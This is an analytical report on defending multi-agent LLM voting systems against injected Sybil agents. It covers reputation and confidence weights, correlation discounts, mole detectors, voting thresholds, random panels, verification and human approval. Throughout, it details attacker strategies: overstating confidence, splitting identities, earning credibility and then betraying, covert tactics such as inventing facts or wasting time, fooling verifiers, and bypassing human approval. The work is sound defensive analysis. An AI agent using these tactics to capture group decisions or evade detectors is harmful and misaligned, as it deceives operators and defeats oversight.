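*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted* flagged 59.2% to 90.6% of reviewers as probable Sybils, depending on the chain, so the raw ratings are a poor basis for weights. Suppose genuine clients give an agent 40 points out of 100 and all the flagged reviewers give it 100. Its average would be about 76 on the least affected chain and 94 on the most affected one. This is a worst case, because the flagged reviewers probably don't all work for one party, and some may be genuine.

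A plain average of ratings is also symmetric, so an attacker can copy it in the way Cheng and Friedman describe. Accepting ratings only from clients who have paid for a service would raise the cost of an attack. But an attacker who owns both the agent and the client pays themselves for the service and loses only the blockchain's transaction fee.

### Weights based on confidence

A system could ignore history and weight each answer by how sure the agent is of it. Zheng and co-authors proposed such a protocol, CP-WBFT, for groups that may include Byzantine agents. Each agent reports an answer with a confidence score, and the others favour the answers with the highest scores.

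How much influence an agent gains by overstating its confidence depends on how the system uses confidence scores. If the system adds up the confidence behind each answer, and honest agents report 0.8 on average, an injected agent that claims 1.0 counts as much as 1.25 honest ones. If agents instead adopt the most confident answer, one injected agent can mislead the whole group. Under either rule, an attacker benefits from splitting into several identities, because each new one can claim full confidence with no added effort.

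*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested CP-WBFT against an attacker that always reported a confidence of 1.0. Each group had seven agents: four on a stronger model, two on a weaker one, and one attacker that submitted wrong answers. The agents exchanged answers for six rounds. On 100 mathematics problems, the individual accuracy of the stronger agents, which ran on GPT-4o-mini, fell from about 80% before the exchange to between 41% and 50% afterwards, depending on which agents could communicate. On 30 common-sense questions, the accuracy of GPT-5 agents fell from about 84% to between 17% and 39%.

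These results come from researchers with a rival protocol. Zheng and co-authors designed their protocol for agents that report their confidence honestly, and their own test used ten hand-picked school maths problems. But the weakness follows from the design, since a Byzantine agent can lie about its confidence as easily as about its answer.

### Weights that the receiver assigns

The rival protocol, Self-Anchored Consensus, dates from May 2026 and has each agent judge the others' answers for itself. The designer first chooses *F*, the largest number of unreliable agents that any agent should have to deal with. Each round then has four steps:

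1. Every agent sends its current answer to the agents it is connected to.
2. It scores each answer it receives from 0 to 1, and scores its own answer in the same way.
3. Among the answers that score lower than its own, it discards up to *F* of the worst.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and then revises its own answer or keeps it.

The third step resembles the filter for extreme numbers, but it removes answers that look wrong instead of unusually high or low ones, so it can handle answers with no natural order.

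In the same tests with one attacker, the majority of honest agents ended with the right answer on 78% to 79% of the mathematics problems, compared with 38% to 49% under CP-WBFT. On the common-sense questions, they did so 77% to 83% of the time, compared with 17% to 27% under CP-WBFT.

The hardest test used problems from a mathematics competition and had four honest agents on GPT-5.6 Sol and three attackers (43% of the group). The honest majority was right 93.3% of the time with Self-Anchored Consensus and 10% with CP-WBFT. However, all four honest agents had the right answer to every problem before any exchange, so a simple count of the first answers, without any discussion, would have scored 100%. Self-Anchored Consensus also needs *n*(1 + 2*T*) calls to a language model for *n* agents and *T* rounds, which is 91 calls here, compared with seven for the simple count.

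It did help in tests where some honest agents were weak. On a larger set of 500 mathematics problems, agents running on a very small model improved from about 43% to between 55% and 60%, and the stronger agents improved slightly.

An attacker can't earn trust early and exploit it later, because the agents calculate new scores each round based only on the current answers. For the same reason, a good record can't protect an honest agent whose answer looks wrong. An overconfident agent may also discard correct answers and keep its own wrong one, which the protocol's designers identify as a main weakness.

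Splitting can still help the attacker. If *F* is 3 and ten injected agents send the same wrong answer, each honest agent reads it at least seven times. Even if no honest agent changes its mind, the ten injected votes outnumber the nine honest ones in a simple final count. The protocol limits persuasion, but the system still needs a limit on who can vote.

The attackers in the tests also just replayed wrong answers from a weak model and didn't try to write arguments that would score well. The defence made almost no difference against the trained attacker in Ju and colleagues' number game, although the agents in that game had nothing to check an answer against.

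### Credibility from past tasks

Past accuracy is another possible basis for weights. An operator who later learns the right answers can estimate an agent's accuracy from *c* correct answers in *n* tasks:

*r* = (*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The added 1 and 2 start every new agent at 0.5 and prevent a few lucky answers from producing a perfect score. For independent voters with known accuracy who choose between two equally likely options, the most accurate group decision comes from giving each voter this weight:

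*w* = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

| Record | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| No tasks yet | 0.50 | 0 |
| 79 of 98 right | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| 98 of 98 right | 0.99 | 4.60 |
| 98 of 99 right | 0.98 | 3.90 |

This rule works well against an attacker with little time, because new agents have no weight and adding any number of them just before a vote has no effect. An agent that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so its vote counts as evidence for the other option.

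The rule is weak against a patient attacker. Nine honest agents with an accuracy of 0.8 have a total weight of 12.5, while three injected agents with perfect records have 13.8, so three are enough to outvote them instead of the ten needed in an unweighted vote. An attacker can build such records by running a better model than the honest agents do, or by joining only easy tasks. After voting wrongly together once, each injected agent has one error in 99 tasks, and its weight falls from 4.60 to 3.90, still nearly three times that of an honest agent.

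Operators can reduce the damage by capping each agent's weight. With a cap of 1.39, the attacker again needs ten agents. But a cap also limits the influence of honest agents that are more accurate. Giving more weight to recent or important tasks would penalize a betrayal more heavily, but by then the attacker has already won the vote.

An attacker still gains by splitting into several identities, because one agent's work can build credibility for all of them. For example, the attacker can run one good agent and submit its answers under ten names. To detect this, the operator would have to notice that the answers under all ten names are always the same.

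The scores also depend on how the operator determines which answers are correct. If the operator treats the group's decisions as correct, ten injected agents that outvote nine honest ones gain credibility each time they impose a wrong answer, while the honest agents lose it. After a few such votes, the attacker could win with fewer than ten agents.

### Discounting votes that agree too often

Ten agents that follow one instruction should resemble one another more than ten independent ones do. FoolsGold uses this similarity to defend federated learning, a form of machine learning in which many devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server averages the results. An attacker can add false devices that all train their copies to make the same mistake, so FoolsGold gives less weight to contributors that resemble one another.

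Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, explain the steps:

1. The server adds up all the changes to the model that each device has sent so far.
2. It calculates how similar each device's total is to every other device's.
3. If a device resembles one that has an even closer match elsewhere, the server reduces the similarity score between them. This protects honest devices that happen to look a little like the false ones.
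4. Each device gets a preliminary weight of 1 minus its highest remaining similarity.
5. The server rescales these weights so that the highest is 1, then exaggerates the differences between them.

For example, suppose an honest device has a similarity of 0.4 with a false device, and the false device has a similarity of 1 with another device. The third step multiplies the 0.4 by 0.4/1, which reduces it to 0.16. The false device and its perfect match both get a preliminary weight of zero.

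FoolsGold was much more resistant to attack than simple averaging when one server received updates from every device. It worked poorly in networks without a server, where each computer receives only its neighbours' models. Werthenbach and Pouwelse developed SybilWall, a version for such networks in which computers also pass on information about more distant ones. In their tests, attackers with fewer false identities did better against SybilWall, which removes the usual reason to create many.

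A voting program could compare agents' past votes in the same way, but votes contain much less information than changes to a model. If two independent agents are each right 95% of the time and choose between two options, they agree on 90.5% of questions. The probability that they agree on twenty questions in a row is 0.905²⁰, or about 14%. Nine such agents form 36 pairs, so after twenty questions about five pairs of honest agents would have identical records and could be mistaken for coordinated voters, and this number increases with the agents' accuracy.

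Comparing only the agents' errors avoids this problem, because agents can agree on correct answers without coordinating. But the operator then needs to know the right answers, and accurate agents make few errors to compare. Honest agents running on the same model also share many of their errors.

Discounting correlated voters can backfire. Suppose an operator counts each side of a vote at its effective number of votes, which is lower when voters are correlated. Ten injected agents that have always voted identically count as one vote, and nine honest agents on the same model, with a correlation of 0.5, count as 1.8 and win. But if the attacker runs the ten agents on different models and lets them vote freely until the important decision, their past correlation might be only 0.2. They then count as 3.6 votes and win by two to one, whereas in an equal count they would have won by only one vote.

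An attacker can also use the defence against a particular honest agent by injecting another agent that copies its votes. A rule like FoolsGold's would cut the weight of both, and the adjustment in the third step wouldn't help because each is the other's closest match. Secret ballots make copying harder, but an injected agent that runs on the same model as the honest one can often predict its votes.

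These discounts therefore work best against careless attackers who run many copies of one agent and use them repeatedly, since agreement among ten agents in a single vote is weak evidence of coordination. The operator can make the discount fairer by asking which model each agent runs on and comparing each pair of agents only with other pairs on the same model. However, an attacker may lie about the model, and there may be few honest agents to compare against.

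### Unusual messages and hidden intentions

If agents discuss a question before voting, their messages provide more evidence of coordination than their ballots. An operator can look for near-identical wording, replies that arrive at the same moment, or agents that endorse only one another. Some systems represent the conversation as a network and train a model to recognise unusual patterns of influence. These signs can have innocent causes. Agents built from the same template often use the same phrases, and an orchestrator that sends a task to every agent at once will get many replies together. An attacker can also disguise shared wording by having a language model rewrite each message in a different style.

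In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried to detect malicious agents that avoid obvious signs of malice. They inserted one such agent into groups running on GPT-4o-mini and gave it one of four tactics: argue for an inferior answer, present invented facts as common knowledge, shift the discussion to a different question, or waste time with needless detail.

The detector AgentXposed uses a language model to read each agent's messages and rate the agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes honesty and humility. The model updates the ratings as the conversation continues. If they shift by more than one point on average, the detector asks the agent follow-up questions based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method, and looks for contradictions. It has access only to what the agents write, not to their instructions.

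The results below are for groups of equals that discuss a question and then vote.

| Tactic | Share of flagged agents that were malicious | Share of malicious agents that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for an inferior answer | 82% | 74% |
| Inventing facts | 78% | 68% |
| Shifting the question | 78% | 66% |
| Wasting time | 76% | 56% |

The detector did better against undisguised attacks, such as openly stating false facts, catching as many as 95% of the malicious agents in groups with a central coordinator. Tactics that did less damage to the answers tended to be harder to detect. Malicious agents that wasted time barely changed their groups' accuracy but greatly increased how much text the groups produced.

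Even imperfect detection could help when a vote is packed with injected agents. If an operator removed 74% of ten injected agents and no honest ones, an average of 2.6 would remain against nine honest agents. In the earlier two-option example, two injected agents win 9% of the time and four win 26%.

It is doubtful that the detection rate would carry over, because Xie and colleagues tested only one malicious agent at a time. The detector also flags agents that behave inconsistently with their group. If ten of nineteen agents are injected, the attacker's behaviour is the norm and the honest agents may stand out instead. If an injected agent holds the same false position from its first message, the detector also has no honest period to compare it with.

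About one in five of the flagged agents was honest, and removing an honest agent leaves one fewer vote against the attacker. Every test group contained a malicious agent, so the results don't show how often the detector would flag an agent in a group without one.

Xie and colleagues measured what happened when the system removed flagged agents under the first tactic. Accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points in several knowledge and arithmetic tests but fell on programming tasks, perhaps because those groups needed all their members. Reminding flagged agents of their proper role instead of removing them raised accuracy on the programming tasks by 2 to 4 points. A reminder might correct an agent that has picked up hostile instructions by accident, but it is unlikely to help when the attacker controls the agent's instructions and can repeat them. For an important vote, an operator could instead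 use a flag to delay the decision while a person checks who owns the agents. This limits the harm from a false alarm but gives an attacker who wants a delay a reason to trigger a flag.

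## Decision rules that limit what added votes can do

Identity checks, vote weights and detectors will miss some injected agents. The operator can still choose a decision rule that limits what those agents can achieve, or keep some matters out of the vote.

### Higher thresholds

Suppose nine honest agents all vote for the right option. Under a simple majority, an attacker needs ten injected agents to pass a different option, or nine to force a tie. If an option needs at least two-thirds of the votes, the attacker needs eighteen agents to pass a different option, since that gives it 18 of 27 votes. But five agents are enough to block the right option, which would then have only nine of fourteen votes, or 64%.

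More generally, let *q* be the share of votes that an option needs, *n* the number of honest agents and *m* the number of injected ones. The injected agents can carry an option alone when *m* ≥ *q*(*n* + *m*), and can block one that all the honest agents support when *n* < *q*(*n* + *m*). Rearranging gives:

steering: *m* ≥ *nq* / (1 − *q*)

blocking: *m* > *n*(1 − *q*) / *q*

The two right-hand sides multiply to *n*², so a threshold that doubles the number of agents needed for steering halves the number needed for blocking. For nine honest agents, the numbers are:

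| Votes an option needs | Injected agents needed to carry an option alone | Injected agents needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 10 | 9 |
| At least two-thirds | 18 | 5 |
| At least three-quarters | 27 | 4 |
| At least nine-tenths | 81 | 2 |
| All | Impossible if an honest agent objects | 1 |

Honest mistakes help the attacker more under a high threshold. Each honest agent that backs the attacker's option reduces the number needed for steering by 1/(1 − *q*), which is three at two-thirds and ten at nine-tenths. With six injected agents and nine honest ones that are each right 80% of the time, the outcomes are:

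| Rule | Right option wins | Attacker's option wins | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| Two-thirds | 0% | 9% | 91% |

The higher threshold prevents most wrong decisions here, but it also prevents every right one.

In agreement protocols, *safety* means protection against wrong decisions, and *liveness* means the ability to keep making decisions. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) finds that when computers fail at random, requiring more of them to endorse a decision improves safety but means fewer failures are enough to stop progress. *Optimal Flexible Consensus and its Application to Ethereum* (2023) studies protocols that let users of the same system choose different balances between safety and liveness. Operators of agent groups could vary the balance by type of decision, requiring many votes to release a payment but only a few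 to put it on hold.

A high threshold protects the group only if the fallback for an undecided vote is safe. The software described in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) adopts the first agent's solution if the vote is still undecided after the last permitted round. An attacker who controls the first agent therefore only has to block a decision, which under a two-thirds rule takes five injected agents instead of the eighteen needed to win the vote. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debates about legal questions, avoids deadlock by requiring unanimity at first and accepting a supermajority at the turn limit. A single injected agent can delay that group until the limit, when the lower threshold determines how many agents the attacker needs.

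### Random panels

The operator can also draw a small panel at random and let it decide. Suppose attackers hold 30% of a large electorate and the panel has fifteen members, so the attackers control it if they get at least eight seats. The probability of exactly *k* hostile members is C(15, *k*) × 0.3^*k* × 0.7^(15−*k*). Adding the cases from eight upwards gives:

3.48% + 1.16% + 0.30% + 0.06% + … ≈ 5.0%

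The panel protects the group only while the attackers' share stays low:

| Attackers' share of the electorate | Chance of a hostile majority among fifteen |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 95% |

If registration is open, the attacker can move to lower rows of this table by injecting more agents. An electorate with 700 honest agents and 300 injected ones is in the 30% row. Adding 750 more injected agents raises their share to 60%, and adding about 1,330 instead raises it to 70%. Once most of the electorate is hostile, a larger panel doesn't help, because it reflects the electorate more closely.

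When a panel is drawn from a small group, each draw changes the share of injected agents among those left. *Towards Scaling Blockchain Systems via Sharding* (2018) accounts for this by using the hypergeometric distribution, which is based on counting the possible panels. If four of thirteen agents are injected and the panel has five members, 153 of the 1,287 possible panels, or about 12%, have a majority of injected agents. In a full vote, those four could never outvote the nine correct agents, so using a panel makes the attack easier in this case.

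A panel is still useful where a full vote would use too many resources, or where an attacker might compromise particular voters if it knew in advance who they were. It also makes a narrow hostile majority less reliable, because an attacker with 51% of a large electorate can win every full vote but controls only slightly more than half of the panels.

Repeated decisions need larger panels. If each panel has a 5% chance of being hostile, the chance of at least one hostile panel in twenty decisions is 64%. An attacker who can resubmit a rejected proposal to a new panel needs twenty attempts on average, so the operator should send resubmissions back to the same panel. For a system in which many computers jointly train a model, *Biscotti* (2018) calculates that 26 members keep the chance of a hostile majority below 1% when attackers hold 30% of the stake. The sharding study uses a target failure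 chance of about one in a million. If a quarter of the network is hostile, meeting that target takes 80 members when the panel can tolerate just under half being hostile, and more than 600 when it can tolerate only a third.

To keep the attackers' share from growing, the blockchain Algorand draws committee members at random in proportion to their account balances, which applies vote weighting by stake to the draw. *Algorand* (2016) first analyses random committees on the assumption that more than two-thirds of users are honest, then replaces this with an assumption about who holds the money. The change is necessary because an adversary can introduce as many new nodes as it wishes, as *IRS* (2023) explains.

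Its committees are also very large. *LaKSA* (2020) reports that the benchmark settings call for 2,000 expected members in the early steps and 10,000 in the last, to protect against an adversary with at most 20% of the stake. That many short checks of a transaction record may be practical, but 10,000 language model calls for each decision rarely would be.

### Rules under which extra names never help

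Economists have asked whether a rule could leave voters with no reason to vote twice. They call such a rule *false-name-proof*. Conitzer (2008), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, determined exactly which rules qualify under these assumptions:

- Each vote ranks all the options, and the rule may use chance.
- The rule treats all votes alike and all options alike.
- Nobody ever does better by staying away.
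- Nobody ever does better by casting extra votes, which cost nothing.

Every such rule has a fixed probability of picking an option at random, regardless of the votes. Otherwise, it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every vote ranks higher, or flips a coin between them if the votes are not unanimous.

Suppose there are two options, A and B, and let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the probability that A wins with *x* votes for A and *y* for B, where each has at least one. A voter for A must not gain from casting a second vote, so *P*(*x* + 1, *y*) can't be higher than *P*(*x*, *y*). A newcomer who prefers A must not lose by voting, so *P*(*x* + 1, *y*) can't be lower either. Adding a vote for A therefore leaves the probability unchanged, and the same holds for B. This means *P*(*x*, *y*) always equals *P*(1, 1), which is 1/2 because the rule treats both options alike.

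Nine honest votes for A and one hostile vote for B thus lead to a coin flip. With three options, the rule can go wrong even without an attacker. If every voter ranks A first, B second and C third, A wins whenever the pair drawn includes it, but B wins when the pair is B and C, which happens a third of the time.

These rules remove the benefit of a second identity by giving the first one far too much power. A lone attacker wins half the time against nine correct agents, but would always lose under a simple majority. The theorem is most useful for deciding which assumption to give up. An operator can require money or effort for extra votes, verify identities, or stop treating the options alike.

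### When each extra vote has a cost

Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, keep two options and the equal treatment of votes and options, but put a price on extra votes. Each voter gains 1 if its preferred option wins and 0 otherwise. The first vote is free and each further vote costs *c*, so *c* is the price of an identity as a share of what winning is worth. They prove that one rule responds to the votes more strongly than any other that gives a single voter no reason to cheat. If A has at least as many votes as B and both have at least one, A wins with probability:

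½ + *c*(*x*_A − *x*_B), up to a maximum of 1

A unanimous option always wins. Each extra vote costs *c* and raises an option's chance of winning by at most *c*, so buying one never pays. With *c* at 0.15, the leading option has a 65% chance of winning at 3–2 and a 95% chance at 5–2, and it is certain to win with a lead of four votes.

Suppose winning is worth $1,000 to an attacker and each extra identity costs $100, so *c* is 0.1. Nine honest agents all vote correctly.

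| Attacker's votes | Cost | Chance under simple majority | Expected profit | Chance under the costly-vote rule | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 | 0% | $0 | 0% | $0 |
| 5 | $400 | 0% | −$400 | 10% | −$300 |
| 9 | $800 | 50% | −$300 | 50% | −$300 |
| 10 | $900 | 100% | $100 | 60% | −$300 |
| 14 | $1,300 | 100% | −$300 | 100% | −$300 |

Under a simple majority with a coin flip for ties, the tenth vote raises the attacker's chance of winning from 50% to 100%, which makes the whole purchase worthwhile. The costly-vote rule spreads that increase over many votes, so no single vote is worth its price. The drawback is that randomness affects every close decision, including those where all the voters are honest.

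Wagman and Conitzer also prove that if voters' preferences are independent draws from the same distribution, then as the electorate grows, the rule almost always picks the option that would win an honest majority vote. Chance affects the outcome only when the vote is within 1/(2*c*) votes of a tie, and large electorates rarely come that close.

Small groups with cheap identities don't get this benefit. If an identity costs $1 and the decision is worth $1,000, the result is certain only when the lead reaches 500 votes. An option that leads nine votes to one has a 50.8% chance of winning, hardly better than Conitzer's coin flip.

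The rule also fails when several parties share the cost. In a 2–2 tie with *c* at 0.15, the two supporters of A can each add a vote. This raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer find the best rule that resists such coalitions, but it responds much less to votes. A 5–2 lead wins 66% of the time instead of 95%, and large electorates no longer make the result reliable. With *c* at 0.1 and each voter favouring A with a probability between one-third and two-thirds, the rule picks the wrong side at least 40% of the time as the number of voters approaches infinity.

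An operator would also need to know what the decision is worth to the attacker. If the rule is designed for a value of $1,000 but the true value is $10,000, each $100 vote buys up to $1,000 of expected gain. *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2014) extends the analysis to arbitrary costs of identities, but the operator still has to compare the cost with the attacker's gain.

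### Protecting the status quo

Many group decisions are about whether to change something, and wrongly keeping things as they are often does less harm than wrongly changing them. In *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019) therefore do not treat the options equally. They want a rule that stops false voters from forcing a change against the will of the genuine majority but still lets genuine voters make changes.

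Let *σ* be the share of false voters in the electorate. In the worst case, all of them vote for a proposal, along with exactly half of the genuine voters. The proposal then has this share of the votes:

*σ* + (1 − *σ*)/2 = ½ + *σ*/2

Any proposal with more than that must have the support of most genuine voters. For *n* honest agents and *m* injected ones, it needs more than *m* + *n*/2 votes. With nine honest agents, this gives:

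| Injected agents | Votes needed for a change | Honest votes needed if the attacker supports it | Honest votes needed if the attacker opposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 of 12 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 9 of 13 | 5 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 of 14 | 5 | Impossible |
| 10 | 15 of 19 | 5 | Impossible |

The attacker cannot pass a change that fewer than five honest agents support. But once injected agents make up a third of the electorate, they can block every change. This is the same limit as the Byzantine bound, as Shahaf and colleagues point out. They also extend the approach to several proposals and to choosing a number, where their rule discards enough of the extreme votes to protect the current value.

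The guarantee depends on knowing *σ*, or at least an upper limit on it. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters and adding a margin of safety. In a group of nineteen agents, the operator might as well check them all. In a large open electorate, the estimate may be out of date by the time of the vote. If the operator finds three injected agents among twelve and fixes the threshold at 62.5%, an attacker who then raises the number of injected agents to sixteen can force any change alone.

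The 2019 analysis also assumes that every honest voter takes part, but agents can time out or reply in the wrong format. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by adding imaginary votes for the status quo. In one of its examples, three honest voters want to keep the status quo, but two of them don't vote, and two false voters want a change. Under a simple majority of the votes cast, the change wins two to one. With two imaginary votes added, the status quo wins three to two. When everyone votes, adding one imaginary vote for each false voter gives the same threshold as in the table. To allow for absent voters as well, the operator has to add more, which makes legitimate changes harder to pass.

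This approach needs a status quo that the group can tolerate, such as leaving a payment unpaid for now. It doesn't suit choosing between diagnoses, because none of them is the default, and it harms the group if the status quo is a program with a known security hole.

### Checking the answer

Some questions don't need a vote, because someone can check the proposed answers. If the nine reviewers disagree about whether a change breaks a program, the operator can test the program. How many agents support the change doesn't matter, provided the injected agents can't edit the tests or choose who runs them. A formal proof is stronger still, because a small program can verify each step, but it only proves the statement someone wrote down, which may not be what the group needed to know.

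Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how often such checks improve on a vote. For each of three open models, they took the most common of sixteen answers to each of 150 competition-mathematics questions. The same model then wrote eight programs to solve the question, and if enough programs agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the vote. When five had to agree, this corrected 2.81 errors per 100 cases and introduced 0.67. When six had to agree, it corrected 2.59 and introduced none. They caution that a program that runs successfully may still solve the wrong problem.

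The gains are small partly because, when the vote was wrong, the right answer appeared among the sixteen responses only 43% of the time. A vote packed with malicious agents should leave more room for improvement, because the honest agents may have found the right answer and been outvoted. Ma and Zhang also found no proven benefit from combining a weaker model's vote with a stronger model's corrections, compared with using the stronger model alone. An operator who has a trusted and more accurate model could therefore ask it directly and skip the vote.

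Checks that rely on another model's judgement have a mixed record:

- *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) tested a trained verifier on cases where correct answers were in the minority. It picked a correct one 92.9% of the time in Countdown, a number puzzle, but only 38.3% of the time on the school math problems of GSM8K.
- *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) used a model to judge competing plans for multi-step workflows. The check fixed 90 wrong majority decisions and overturned 175 correct ones.

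Neither study included an attacker, who could also write wrong answers designed to pass the check. If the verifier is easy to persuade, the attacker only has to fool the verifier instead of winning a majority.

If checks are expensive, the operator has to choose which decisions to check. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) shows when the seemingly natural choice, checking close votes, goes wrong. In its mathematical model, each of nine agents normally errs 20% of the time, but in a tenth of cases they share a bad source that raises their error rate. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can check about a quarter of the decisions.

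| Error rate when the source is bad | Final error if the verifier checks close votes | If it checks at random | If it checks where the expected benefit is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.93% | 9.06% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 9.98% | 9.41% | 6.73% |

With the worse source, 24% of unanimous votes are wrong, so the best policy checks those first. The model has no attacker, but injection is another reason to check lopsided votes. If the operator checks only margins of up to three votes, an attacker facing nine correct agents can avoid the check by adding thirteen agents instead of ten. Checking some votes at random would keep the attacker from knowing which margin is safe.

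### Reserved seats and vetoes

When nobody can test the answer to a question, the operator can reserve part of the decision for trusted agents. For example, five trusted agents might have one vote each, while all the other agents together control a fixed number of votes, which all go to whichever option most of them support. An attacker can't gain more than that fixed number of votes, however many agents they inject.

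The number of open votes has to be small. The next table assumes two options, a simple majority, an attacker who controls the open group, and trusted agents that are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently.

| Votes for the open group | Trusted errors the attacker needs | Chance that the attacker's option wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 6% |
| 2 | 2 of 5 | 26% |
| 4 | 1 of 5 | 67% |

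If the trusted agents run on the same model, their errors will overlap and these figures will change. An attacker may also try to compromise a trusted agent, since its vote counts for more than any number of injected ones. With no open votes, the rest of the group can only give advice.

A veto limits the effect of added approvals but not of added objections. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used fourteen language models to judge whether other models' outputs were valid. The judges approved outputs too readily, so a simple majority vote had a maximum error of 14.8% across six models whose outputs people had annotated. After the researchers repaired gaps in the data, rejecting any output that at least four judges objected to reduced the maximum error to 2.8%.

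The test had no attackers, but a simple calculation suggests that a fixed veto would resist injected approvals. Suppose nine honest reviewers with an accuracy of 0.8 judge a harmful change, and any four objections stop it. The change passes only if at least six of the nine err, which happens 0.3% of the time, however many approvals an attacker adds.

The same rule is weak against objections from injected agents. Honest mistakes alone block 9% of good changes. Two injected agents raise this to 56%, and four can block every change. An operator can avoid this by counting objections only from trusted agents, or by having an objection trigger a test or a human review instead of a final rejection.

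### Irreversible actions and human approval

The harm from a captured vote depends on what the system does with the result. If nineteen agents vote to send a payment and the program sends it at once, nobody can correct the outcome, whereas a vote that only prepares the payment leaves time for someone to notice that ten of the voters joined that morning. The operator can let votes decide actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting a change or testing it on a copy, and require separate permission to delete data, transfer money or publish.

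Microsoft recommends stricter approval requirements for actions that are harder to reverse and could do more damage. It also advises that the program, not the agents, decide when to ask for approval, and that the program build the request from the operations the system will actually carry out instead of the agents' own description. This would prevent injected agents in a packed group from deciding by vote that an action needs no approval, or from describing a payment to the attacker as a routine refund.

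Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In tests reported in 2026, Microsoft's testers bypassed it very often, and they exploited this failure more consistently than any other. Operators therefore shouldn't treat a person's approval as a reason to leave voting open to any agent.

A packed vote could also mislead the person who approves the action. A busy reviewer may be reassured to read that "nineteen agents reviewed this and a majority approved" and not ask who the nineteen were. The approval request would be more useful if it stated how many verified principals are behind each side, when their agents joined, and what evidence the minority gave.
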